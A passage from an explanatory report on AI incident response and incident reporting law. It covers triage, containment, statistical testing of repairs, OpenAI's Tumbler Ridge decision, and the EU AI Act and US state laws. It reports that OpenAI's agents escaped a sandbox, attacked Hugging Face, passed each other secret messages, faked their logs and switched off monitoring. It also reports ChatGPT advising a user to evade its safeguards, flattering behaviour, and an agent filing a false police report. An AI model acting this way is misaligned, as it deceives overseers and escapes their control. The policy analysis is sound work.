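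Some of that gap reflects how new the services were. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Most of the incidents also did not involve harmful content. Among the serious ones the researchers read closely, only 14.5% involved bad output, and the rest were slowdowns and failed deployments. But the researchers add that users often discover bad output, so people probably make more than 38.3% of the reports about harmful content.

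Reports from people are also harder to send to the right place. Staff had to reassign 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people reported, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors caught. A monitor's ticket can include the name of the failing service, while a customer can usually describe only what appeared on the screen.

### Who gets the report

Sidhu and colleagues list triage as an open problem, since AI companies have no standard way to do it. The questions below are ordered by urgency. This order is an original suggestion that nobody has tested.

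| Question | Who joins if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Is somebody in immediate danger? | Safety specialists who can contact the user, the emergency services or the police |
| 2. Could the material show the sexual abuse of a child? | Child protection staff; nobody else opens or forwards it |
| 3. Is the system still producing the output or taking the action? | Engineers on call, who contain it |
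| 4. Could somebody have broken in, changed the system or taken data? | The security team |
| 5. Could the output itself hurt someone? | Content safety staff, with an outside expert if necessary |
| 6. Does the company owe anyone a report, a notice or evidence? | Lawyers |

The team should continue through the questions after a "yes", because one incident may need several kinds of staff. In the painkiller case, somebody should first write back to ask whether the reader took the dose. The answer to the third question is probably yes, so engineers join. The answer to the fourth is unknown, so security staff should check whether someone recently changed the chatbot's instructions, as happened with Grok's prompt. A pharmacist can answer the fifth question in a minute, and lawyers join if anyone was hurt.

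Incidents involving child abuse material also need lawyers early. US providers must report any such material they find to the CyberTipline but, as LawAI explains, have no duty to search for it. The US Constitution limits searches by the government, not by private companies. But if officials pushed companies hard enough to search, courts could treat the companies' searches as the government's own.

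Microsoft wants staff to feel safe raising an alarm early, reasoning that a needless escalation does little harm and a late one can do a lot. This is good advice for a single report, but less clearly so for thousands of automated alerts. False alarms take engineers away from real incidents, as Chen and colleagues note.

### Containing the harm before finding the cause

Microsoft divides the repair into three stages:

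1. **The first hour.** The team blocks prompts known to cause the problem, turns on filters or restricts access. For the painkiller, it could replace any answer that contains a dose with a link to the official leaflet.
2. **The next 24 hours.** The team looks for variants, such as the same mistake in another language or about a similar drug, and extends the block to cover them. Microsoft expects this to involve thousands of items, too many for people to check by hand.
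3. **The following days or weeks.** Engineers fix the source, for example by updating a classifier, adjusting the model or correcting a document that the chatbot looks things up in.

The team contains the harm first because finding the cause can take a long time. Brennen (2026) writes in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that it takes weeks for some AI systems. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The wrong dose could come from the training data, a bad document, a recent update or something earlier in the conversation, and Microsoft warns that an investigation may never isolate a single defect. Chen and colleagues found that engineers often fixed a problem without repairing its cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code.

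Suppose the wrong dose injures ten readers a week, as in the earlier comparison with a trivia error. If the company waited three weeks for a diagnosis before blocking the answer, it could expect 30 more injuries, compared with about 0.06 if it blocked the answer within an hour of the first report.

Investigators can work while others contain the harm, but the team should record the prompt, the output, the model version and any hidden instructions before it changes anything, provided this takes minutes and not hours. A new filter or a changed instruction may make the original output impossible to reproduce. Brennen also wants a written policy on when to keep watching an attacker and when to cut them off. Watching can reveal what a thief is after, but it's hard to justify while a chatbot is injuring people.

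Microsoft tests readiness by whether a team can carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. A company could pass this test and still let the harm continue for days, because the 60 minutes start at the declaration. If the reader's email sits in a general inbox from Friday to Monday, those three days don't count. A team should also measure the time from the first report. With the Grok images, eleven days passed between X Corp.'s crisis protocol and xAI's block on requests to the public account.

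Containment has drawbacks too. Blocking every answer about the painkiller would also stop correct answers, including those that worried parents need. Blocking only particular wordings stops fewer correct answers, but users can get around the block by rephrasing, often without meaning to. Microsoft calls lists of blocked wordings necessary at first but "a losing proposition as a permanent solution".

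### Why one clean test proves little

After repairing ordinary software, an engineer can repeat the steps that caused the fault and see whether it returns. This test is less reliable for a chatbot whose wording depends partly on chance, because it might give a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time.

Suppose the true chance of a bad answer is p, and each test is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no bad answers in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

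(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper bound at the 95% confidence level, which means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The system's true failure rate could be lower than the bound, or even zero.

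The table shows the bound for different numbers of clean tests. The first two rows use the exact formula because the shortcut doesn't work well there.

| Clean tests in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad answers a day that this allows, at a million similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 139,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

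A team that tries the reported question once, gets a safe answer and closes the case has learned almost nothing. Even after 300 tests without a bad answer, a very popular service could still be giving 10,000 bad answers a day.

It also helps to measure the failure rate before the repair. If the chatbot gave the wrong dose half the time, five clean tests afterwards are fairly good evidence of an improvement, because an unrepaired system would pass all five only 3% of the time. If it gave the wrong dose once in 100 times, the team needs about 300 clean tests to show that the repair had any effect.

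### Setting a watch period

Microsoft recommends a watch period after each of its three stages, with explicit criteria for ending it, but doesn't suggest a length. The rule of three can supply one. The team first chooses the highest failure rate it will accept, r. It then works out how many answers it can check each day, c, and what share of bad answers its checker would catch, s. If it finds no failures,

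days needed = 3 / (r × s × c)

Suppose the company will accept at most one wrong dose in 100,000 answers, and can check 50,000 answers a day with a classifier that catches 80% of wrong doses. The watch period is then 3 / (0.00001 × 0.8 × 50,000), or 7.5 days. If the classifier caught every wrong dose, the period would be six days.

If one bad answer turns up, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the watch period lengthens to nearly 12 days. If the team changes the repair or engineers update the model, the count should start again, because the earlier tests were run on a different system.

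The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what people will really ask. Asking the reader's exact question 300,000 times would show very little about how the system answers the same question in Spanish, which is why Microsoft asks teams to test under varied conditions. Real conversations are a more realistic sample, but a failure found there has already reached a user. A sensible team would both run tests and check real conversations. It would also set a minimum period of perhaps two weeks, whatever the formula gives, because a new document or a seasonal change in questions can bring the problem back.

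No practical watch period is long enough for the worst harms. A team would need about 1.1 billion checks without a failure to show that a service with a million relevant prompts a day gives out workable weapon instructions less than once a year. The team would have to rely on several separate safeguards as well as testing.

The team can close the painkiller case when the watch period ends without a failure, even if it knows only some of the contributing causes. Microsoft advises against waiting until the cause is certain. The record of such a case should list the cause as partly unknown, so that a later investigator doesn't treat a guess as a finding.

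### When the danger is the user

A new filter doesn't help if the urgent problem is a person who may be planning to kill someone. OpenAI had to judge whether the Tumbler Ridge attacker posed that risk.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. An automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because "we did not identify credible and imminent planning". The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

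OpenAI's public standard for referring an account refers to a "risk" of serious harm, while O'Leary's letter refers to "planning". Someone can be a serious risk without having discussed a plan. The letter suggests that the old criteria gave weight to whether a user mentioned a target, means and time, because OpenAI later made the criteria more flexible for users who don't mention these. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under the new criteria.

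OpenAI had apparently begun this change before the shooting, since O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago". The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts already banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have found this account. Any company that lowers a threshold could review its recent borderline cases, which would be manageable because reviewers have already identified them.

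The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT, and OpenAI found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI has promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban, to set up a direct line to the Canadian police, and to regularly check the thresholds its automated systems use. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Trained staff read flagged conversations in context and either dismiss most of them or act on them directly with the user. They pass a small number on for deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the hard cases. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk.

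How much the reviewers understood in June 2025 is still disputed. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, alleging that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, and that leaders declined (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has tested these claims. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company has also gone to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

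Better evidence may arrive soon, because on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the chat logs to be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) also recounts a report by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT had advised the attacker to get round its safeguards by describing shootings as fictional. If that is right, OpenAI had two incidents to handle, because banning the user did not address the advice or the risk that someone else would ask for it.

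### The case against a lower threshold

Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a duty to report more users would encourage companies to watch everyone more closely, and that harmless people could face police investigations "or worse". The duty would presumably spread to email, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai describes how users objected in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it scans conversations and may pass threats to the police.

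Accuracy is a further problem. The Walrus' *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* argues that chatbots are much worse at spotting real danger than people assume. Even a very good detector would flag mostly harmless people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them will attack someone. A detector that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of everyone else would report about 100,000 harmless people to the police, more than 1,100 for each attacker it caught.

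This is a strong argument against automatic reporting, but a weaker one against a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case, because people had read the account and some of the employees involved wanted to call the police. A company could lower its threshold for referring the few cases that trained reviewers find alarming, without sending the police more conversations that only a machine has flagged. It also has milder options. OpenAI can notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it detects signs of acute distress, and in April it planned a similar feature for adults who name a trusted contact.

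Geist accepts that in hindsight a report would have done more good than a ban, but he would judge the company on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He wants companies to publish their standards for escalation and the number of referrals they make each year. Those numbers would be more useful if the police also reported how many referrals turned out to be serious. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether a company's threshold is too high or too low.

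### How much of a conversation to keep

An investigator needs to know what the user saw, but the company may have deleted that record to comply with privacy rules. Microsoft notes that many AI systems log little, delete records quickly and strip out names by default. It advises companies to resolve the conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident, rather than under time pressure during one.

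According to TechInformed, Microsoft Copilot's audit logs show who used it, when, and which files it accessed, but "do not store full prompt and response text". Investigators have to get the text through separate tools. This compromise is reasonable for a suspected data theft, where the list of files may be enough, but in the painkiller case the logs would be nearly useless without the answer.

Storing data for a long time also creates risks. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes identify people in data even after a company has removed the names. Stanford CIS (2026) describes a detailed chat history as a "treasure trove for law enforcement" and argues that the US Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for prompts and responses. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to keep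 documents sealed, not whether police need a warrant, but users can hardly count on the Act to keep their conversations private.

In the same case, about eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so a rule that deleted everything after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence long before anyone asked for it. A company could delete most conversations quickly, keep the text of any that a person reported or a reviewer acted on, and let only a few staff read what it keeps. Users whom a classifier wrongly flags would lose the most privacy under this rule, so a reviewer who dismisses a flag should also release the conversation for deletion.

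### The people who read the reports

Staff who investigate AI abuse may spend days looking at violent or sexual material, which is a different strain from reading firewall logs. Microsoft warns that the psychological effects are measurable and build up over a long incident, and that exhausted people make worse decisions. It recommends scheduled rotation, structured handovers, breaks and peer mentoring, and advises managers to discuss these effects before a crisis. Some teams use visual-spatial activities during breaks to reduce the effect of the material. Microsoft also suggests borrowing methods from content moderators, who have done similar work for years.

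Microsoft gives no figures for how well any of these measures work, but it acknowledges their drawbacks. A reviewer who reads five reports an hour gets through 40 in an eight-hour day, but only 20 if the company limits exposure to four hours. The company then has to hire more reviewers or accept a longer queue, which can leave somebody in danger for longer. It can reduce some exposure by sending reports of child abuse material straight to trained staff, so that a security analyst looking for a break-in never has to open them.

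### Do response playbooks work?

Google's crisis team, Japan's AI Safety Institute and In-Q-Tel have each published advice on handling AI incidents, and each focuses on a different way a response can fail.

At Google, Kumakaw focuses mostly on leadership. One person owns the incident, sets priorities, keeps a single live document that everyone treats as the true account, and looks for links between products. In the painkiller case, that person might find that the company's search assistant uses the same model and gives the same dose.

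The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) focuses on system design. It rates systems by whether staff can see what each part is doing and whether they can stop it. A company that can stop its chatbot but can't see what its parts are doing will tend to shut down too much. The institute recommends recording the prompt and the sources behind each answer, and making it possible to switch off one part while the rest keeps running. Engineers could then disconnect a faulty drug database and leave the chatbot answering other questions.

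Brennen, of In-Q-Tel, argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it. The plan should state what to do with the system during the weeks when nobody knows the cause of an incident. Brennen's list of topics for a written policy also includes who makes decisions, how to reproduce and verify a reported incident, and how to preserve the affected data.

In-Q-Tel found that 95% of 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021 involved no attacker, but those incidents predate ChatGPT, so its emphasis on accidents may be out of date. Malicious use was common in the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied, so a plan for a chatbot should cover malicious use as well as accidents.

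A company could combine all three approaches, since even a good leader can do little without a way to turn the system off. But no published test seems to show that any of these playbooks reduces harm. The Japanese institute illustrates the benefits of its framework with invented companies. In one example, hidden instructions in a list of common questions make a call-centre chatbot announce that all returns are free. Without the framework, the company suspends operations and never finds the cause, whereas with it the system switches to a safe list and keeps running. The institute made up both outcomes, so the example explains the framework but isn't evidence that it works. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute role-playing exercises, which can show people where their plans are weak, and Microsoft recommends at least one exercise a year on an AI incident.

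The closest thing to evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that engineers resolved incidents faster when a troubleshooting guide was available. Guides may well help, but companies are more likely to have written them for familiar problems, which would be quicker to fix anyway. Most of those incidents were also technical faults, where a guide can give exact steps. A guide to handling a suicidal user or a fake nude would have to leave more to judgement.

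Experts seem to regard incident response as unfinished work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective things to develop but didn't include the subject in their ten most important priorities.

Nimura (2026), in *AI-IRS*, proposes a better test for the Japanese framework, which is to recreate real incidents and see whether a system's operators can detect, analyse, contain and recover from them. A company could replay the painkiller error and time how long its engineers take to trace the bad document and disconnect it. The proposal covers only the system's readiness, though, so it wouldn't show whether anyone would have read the email on Friday afternoon.

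## Do reporting laws cover the same incidents?

A company that has contained a harmful output may still have to report it to a government. But the main AI reporting laws in the EU and the United States don't cover most of the incidents described so far, because they apply only to certain systems or only to extreme harm.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition:

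- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents, but not near misses, to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) of the country where the incident happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the text as amended to July 2026. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach that harms people in several EU countries).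 The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk AI, which excludes most of the incidents in question. The Act defines high-risk AI as AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, or for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. A general chatbot isn't normally high-risk, so Article 73 wouldn't apply even if its advice killed someone. A chatbot sold as a medical device could be high-risk, but Article 73 would then cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own reporting rules. The Commission proposes the same limit for other sectors that already have equivalent duties, such as critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

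The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft almost eight weeks late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, if a provider doesn't answer a deployer (the organisation using the system) within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

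Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, so a provider should check which date now applies to its kind of system.

The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) doesn't cover general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. Their providers report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office under a separate rule. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) sets deadlines for the first report. It repeats the Act's limits of 2, 10 and 15 days and adds a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. The rule for systemic-risk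 models is how a death linked to an ordinary chatbot could become reportable in the EU.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the computing power used to train them. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
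2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crime that an AI commits autonomously, or loss of control.

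The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already one of the four kinds. It would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, because a customer writing about violence does not fall under any of them.

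According to CounselStack, a legal database, the reports need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, CalMatters (2025) reported, but the office will publish summary reports starting in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York allows much less time to report one. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

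### The incidents under each definition

Article 73 would cover none of the real incidents below, because none involved a clearly high-risk system. The table therefore compares the EU's rules for general-purpose models with the definition shared by the three US states. It assumes that the laws were in force and applied to the model and place involved in each incident. The interpretations are this report's own, and no regulator has confirmed them, except for California's view of the Hugging Face break-in.

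In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over agents that acted without human control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes an incident in which an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

| Incident | EU rules for general-purpose models | California, New York and Illinois |
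|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers to the Las Vegas bomber | Unclear: (a) and (d) require that the answers led to the harm | Not reportable: far below the threshold for kind 2 |
| The Tumbler Ridge shooting | Unclear: the same question of cause under (a) | Not reportable: eight deaths, and kind 2 needs more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| The sexualised images made with Grok | Unclear: possibly (c), fundamental rights | Not reportable: no kind covers harm to dignity |
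| Intrusions carried out with Claude | Unclear: (d), if the harm to property was serious | Not reportable, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion (kind 2) |
| The flattering GPT-4o update | Not reportable on OpenAI's account, which includes none of the four results | Not reportable: no injury established |
| Suicides alleged in the lawsuits over ChatGPT | Reportable if ChatGPT probably contributed: (a) | Probably not reportable: kind 3 requires loss of control |
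| Grok's "white genocide" posts | Unclear: possibly (c) | Not reportable: no injury |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Unclear: the code mentions cyberattacks, but the harm may not be serious enough | Disputed: kind 4 |
| The false report to the Philadelphia police | Unclear: (c), if it violated someone's rights | Not reportable, unless the agent also deceived its developer (kind 4) |
| Invented: a wrong painkiller dose injures ten readers | Reportable if the injuries are serious: (a) | Not reportable: injury counts only with tampered or stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophe |
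| Invented: a chatbot's help with a nerve agent leads to 60 deaths | Reportable: (a) | Reportable: kind 2 |

The only clearly reportable case in the last column is a hypothetical disaster. Dangerous instructions that nobody has used aren't reportable under any of these laws. In the three states, instructions that help someone kill one person normally aren't reportable either.

The US definition doesn't cover targeted content. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in which a woman says a stalker used GPT-4o to produce long, authoritative-looking documents and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. OpenAI suspended the accounts it had identified. SB 53 wouldn't require a report even if a court accepted everything she says, because she describes harassment, not bodily injury or catastrophe.

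### Other laws that apply to targeted content

Older or more specific laws cover some of the Grok images, but few of these laws require a company to report an incident. The clearest duty is to report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which applies whether or not anybody has been physically injured.

For adults, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. A fake bikini picture may not be explicit enough to be covered. The victim has to find the image and ask the platform to remove it, and no regulator receives a count of incidents from this process.

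A company can apparently violate people's privacy on a huge scale without having a breach to report under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator of a personal data breach, which it defines as a failure of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. That definition is close to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the Grok images don't fit it easily. The Canadian ruling against the companies was about consent, and it came from an investigation that the privacy commissioner started.

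### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said SB 53 didn't require a report because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and because it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Both claims go further than the law's text. The fourth kind of incident the law defines requires no injury. The exclusion for that kind applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

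In July, Arnold and Llerena checked the break-in against each condition for the fourth kind. They thought it arguably met the condition about evaluations. They were less sure about deception, because nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Increased catastrophic risk seemed hardest to establish, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

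The evidence of deception has since become stronger. In August, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The event might also meet the catastrophic risk condition despite the small damage, because that condition concerns the risk an event demonstrates. Hundreds of agents attacked a company without instructions, which is close to the autonomous crime in the law's definition. A regulator could reasonably decide either way.

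At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke before METR published its findings, so he didn't take the faked logs into account.

The state's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, may not settle the point. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, that the attack was foreseeable, and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it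 out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Boone also mentions an event that matches the fourth kind more closely than the break-in does. According to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This is almost exactly what the statute describes as subverting the developer's monitoring. Someone would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

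### Narrow duties or broad ones?

A narrow definition makes it fairly clear when a company has to report and keeps the number of reports small enough for officials to read. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for basing its rules on "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". On this view, the state should first collect evidence about serious events, then widen the law if the evidence supports it.

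The Hugging Face case weakens that argument, because the law produced no report of an event that many people would consider important evidence. Arnold and Llerena point out that a government will usually hear about mass deaths without a reporting law. They also find the fourth kind circular, because a company has to know whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen before it owes a report, yet reports are meant to help people find that out. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed.

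Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of risk. That includes unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety measures, even when nobody was harmed. Mature high-risk industries already collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

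The main objection is the time reporting would take. If a basic report takes four hours to write, OpenAI would need 320 hours to report its 80 losses of control, which is trivial for a company of its size. The office that receives the reports has a harder job. The nonprofits' complaint refers to companies investigating thousands of loss-of-control events. If the state received 5,000 reports and each took an hour to assess, one official would need about two and a half years. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk.

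A broad reporting duty becomes more practical if most reports take little work. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, a simple initial notice when a full report would interfere with repairs, and anonymised or combined reports so that companies aren't punished for finding problems. They would keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

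This combination is better than the current law. Near misses are most useful for spotting patterns, which rarely need a response within 15 days, while a continuing danger needs one within hours. But adding near misses would still leave out the Grok images, which caused actual harm of a kind the states' definition doesn't cover. Legislators would have to add that kind of harm separately.

### Reporting is not response

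The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, separates three activities that people often run together. Its slides for NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define them by purpose, timing and direction:

| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Who tells whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Continuous | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society tell each other |
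| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After an incident, within a set period | Usually a company tells an authority |
| Incident response | Containing the harm and recovering | As soon as someone identifies the incident | Internal teams and affected parties work together |

The Hugging Face break-in lasted about two and a half days, and Hugging Face stopped it without OpenAI's help. A report to California within 15 days could have informed legislators but would have come too late to protect Hugging Face's servers. Other developers needed to know how the agents had escaped so they could check their own test environments, but a confidential report to a state office wouldn't have told them.

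The Forum runs a channel for its members to share vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and it takes no part in mandatory reporting. It warns governments that companies might share less if sharing information could accidentally trigger a duty to report. It also warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against treating a reporting duty as a substitute for the ability to respond. The advice on deadlines suits the industry that gives it, and Article 73 largely addresses the concern by allowing an incomplete first report.

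Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team that wants to retrain a faulty high-risk model to see what went wrong should therefore send at least a first notice beforehand. Putting a temporary filter in front of the model is easier to defend, particularly if the team saves the original version.

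### A field for each law

A company can't tell from the harm category alone whether it must report an incident. "Harmful action" covers both an agent that deletes one customer's files and an agent that causes a fatal explosion. The duty to report depends on other facts: how many people died or were injured, the cost of the damage, the country, whether the system is high-risk, whether anyone tampered with the weights, and whether the model deceived its developer. The eight-field incident record needs a ninth field for reporting duties, with one entry per law.

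Each entry should name the clause, give a status of "reportable", "not reportable" or "unclear", and show when the clock started. For the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI knew of its agents' role by 21 July at the latest, when it announced it. Counting from that day gives these entries:

| Law | Deciding clause | Status | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk systems only | Not reportable | None |
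| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Unclear | 26 July |
| California SB 53 | Kind 4, deception of the developer | Unclear, though the state says no | 5 August |
| New York RAISE Act | The same definition | Not yet in force | 24 July, had it applied |

Lawyers should decide the unclear entries and write down their reasons, including any facts they were missing. If OpenAI's July entry for California had included a note that nobody knew whether the agents had hidden their actions, METR's discovery of the faked logs would have been a reason to reopen it.
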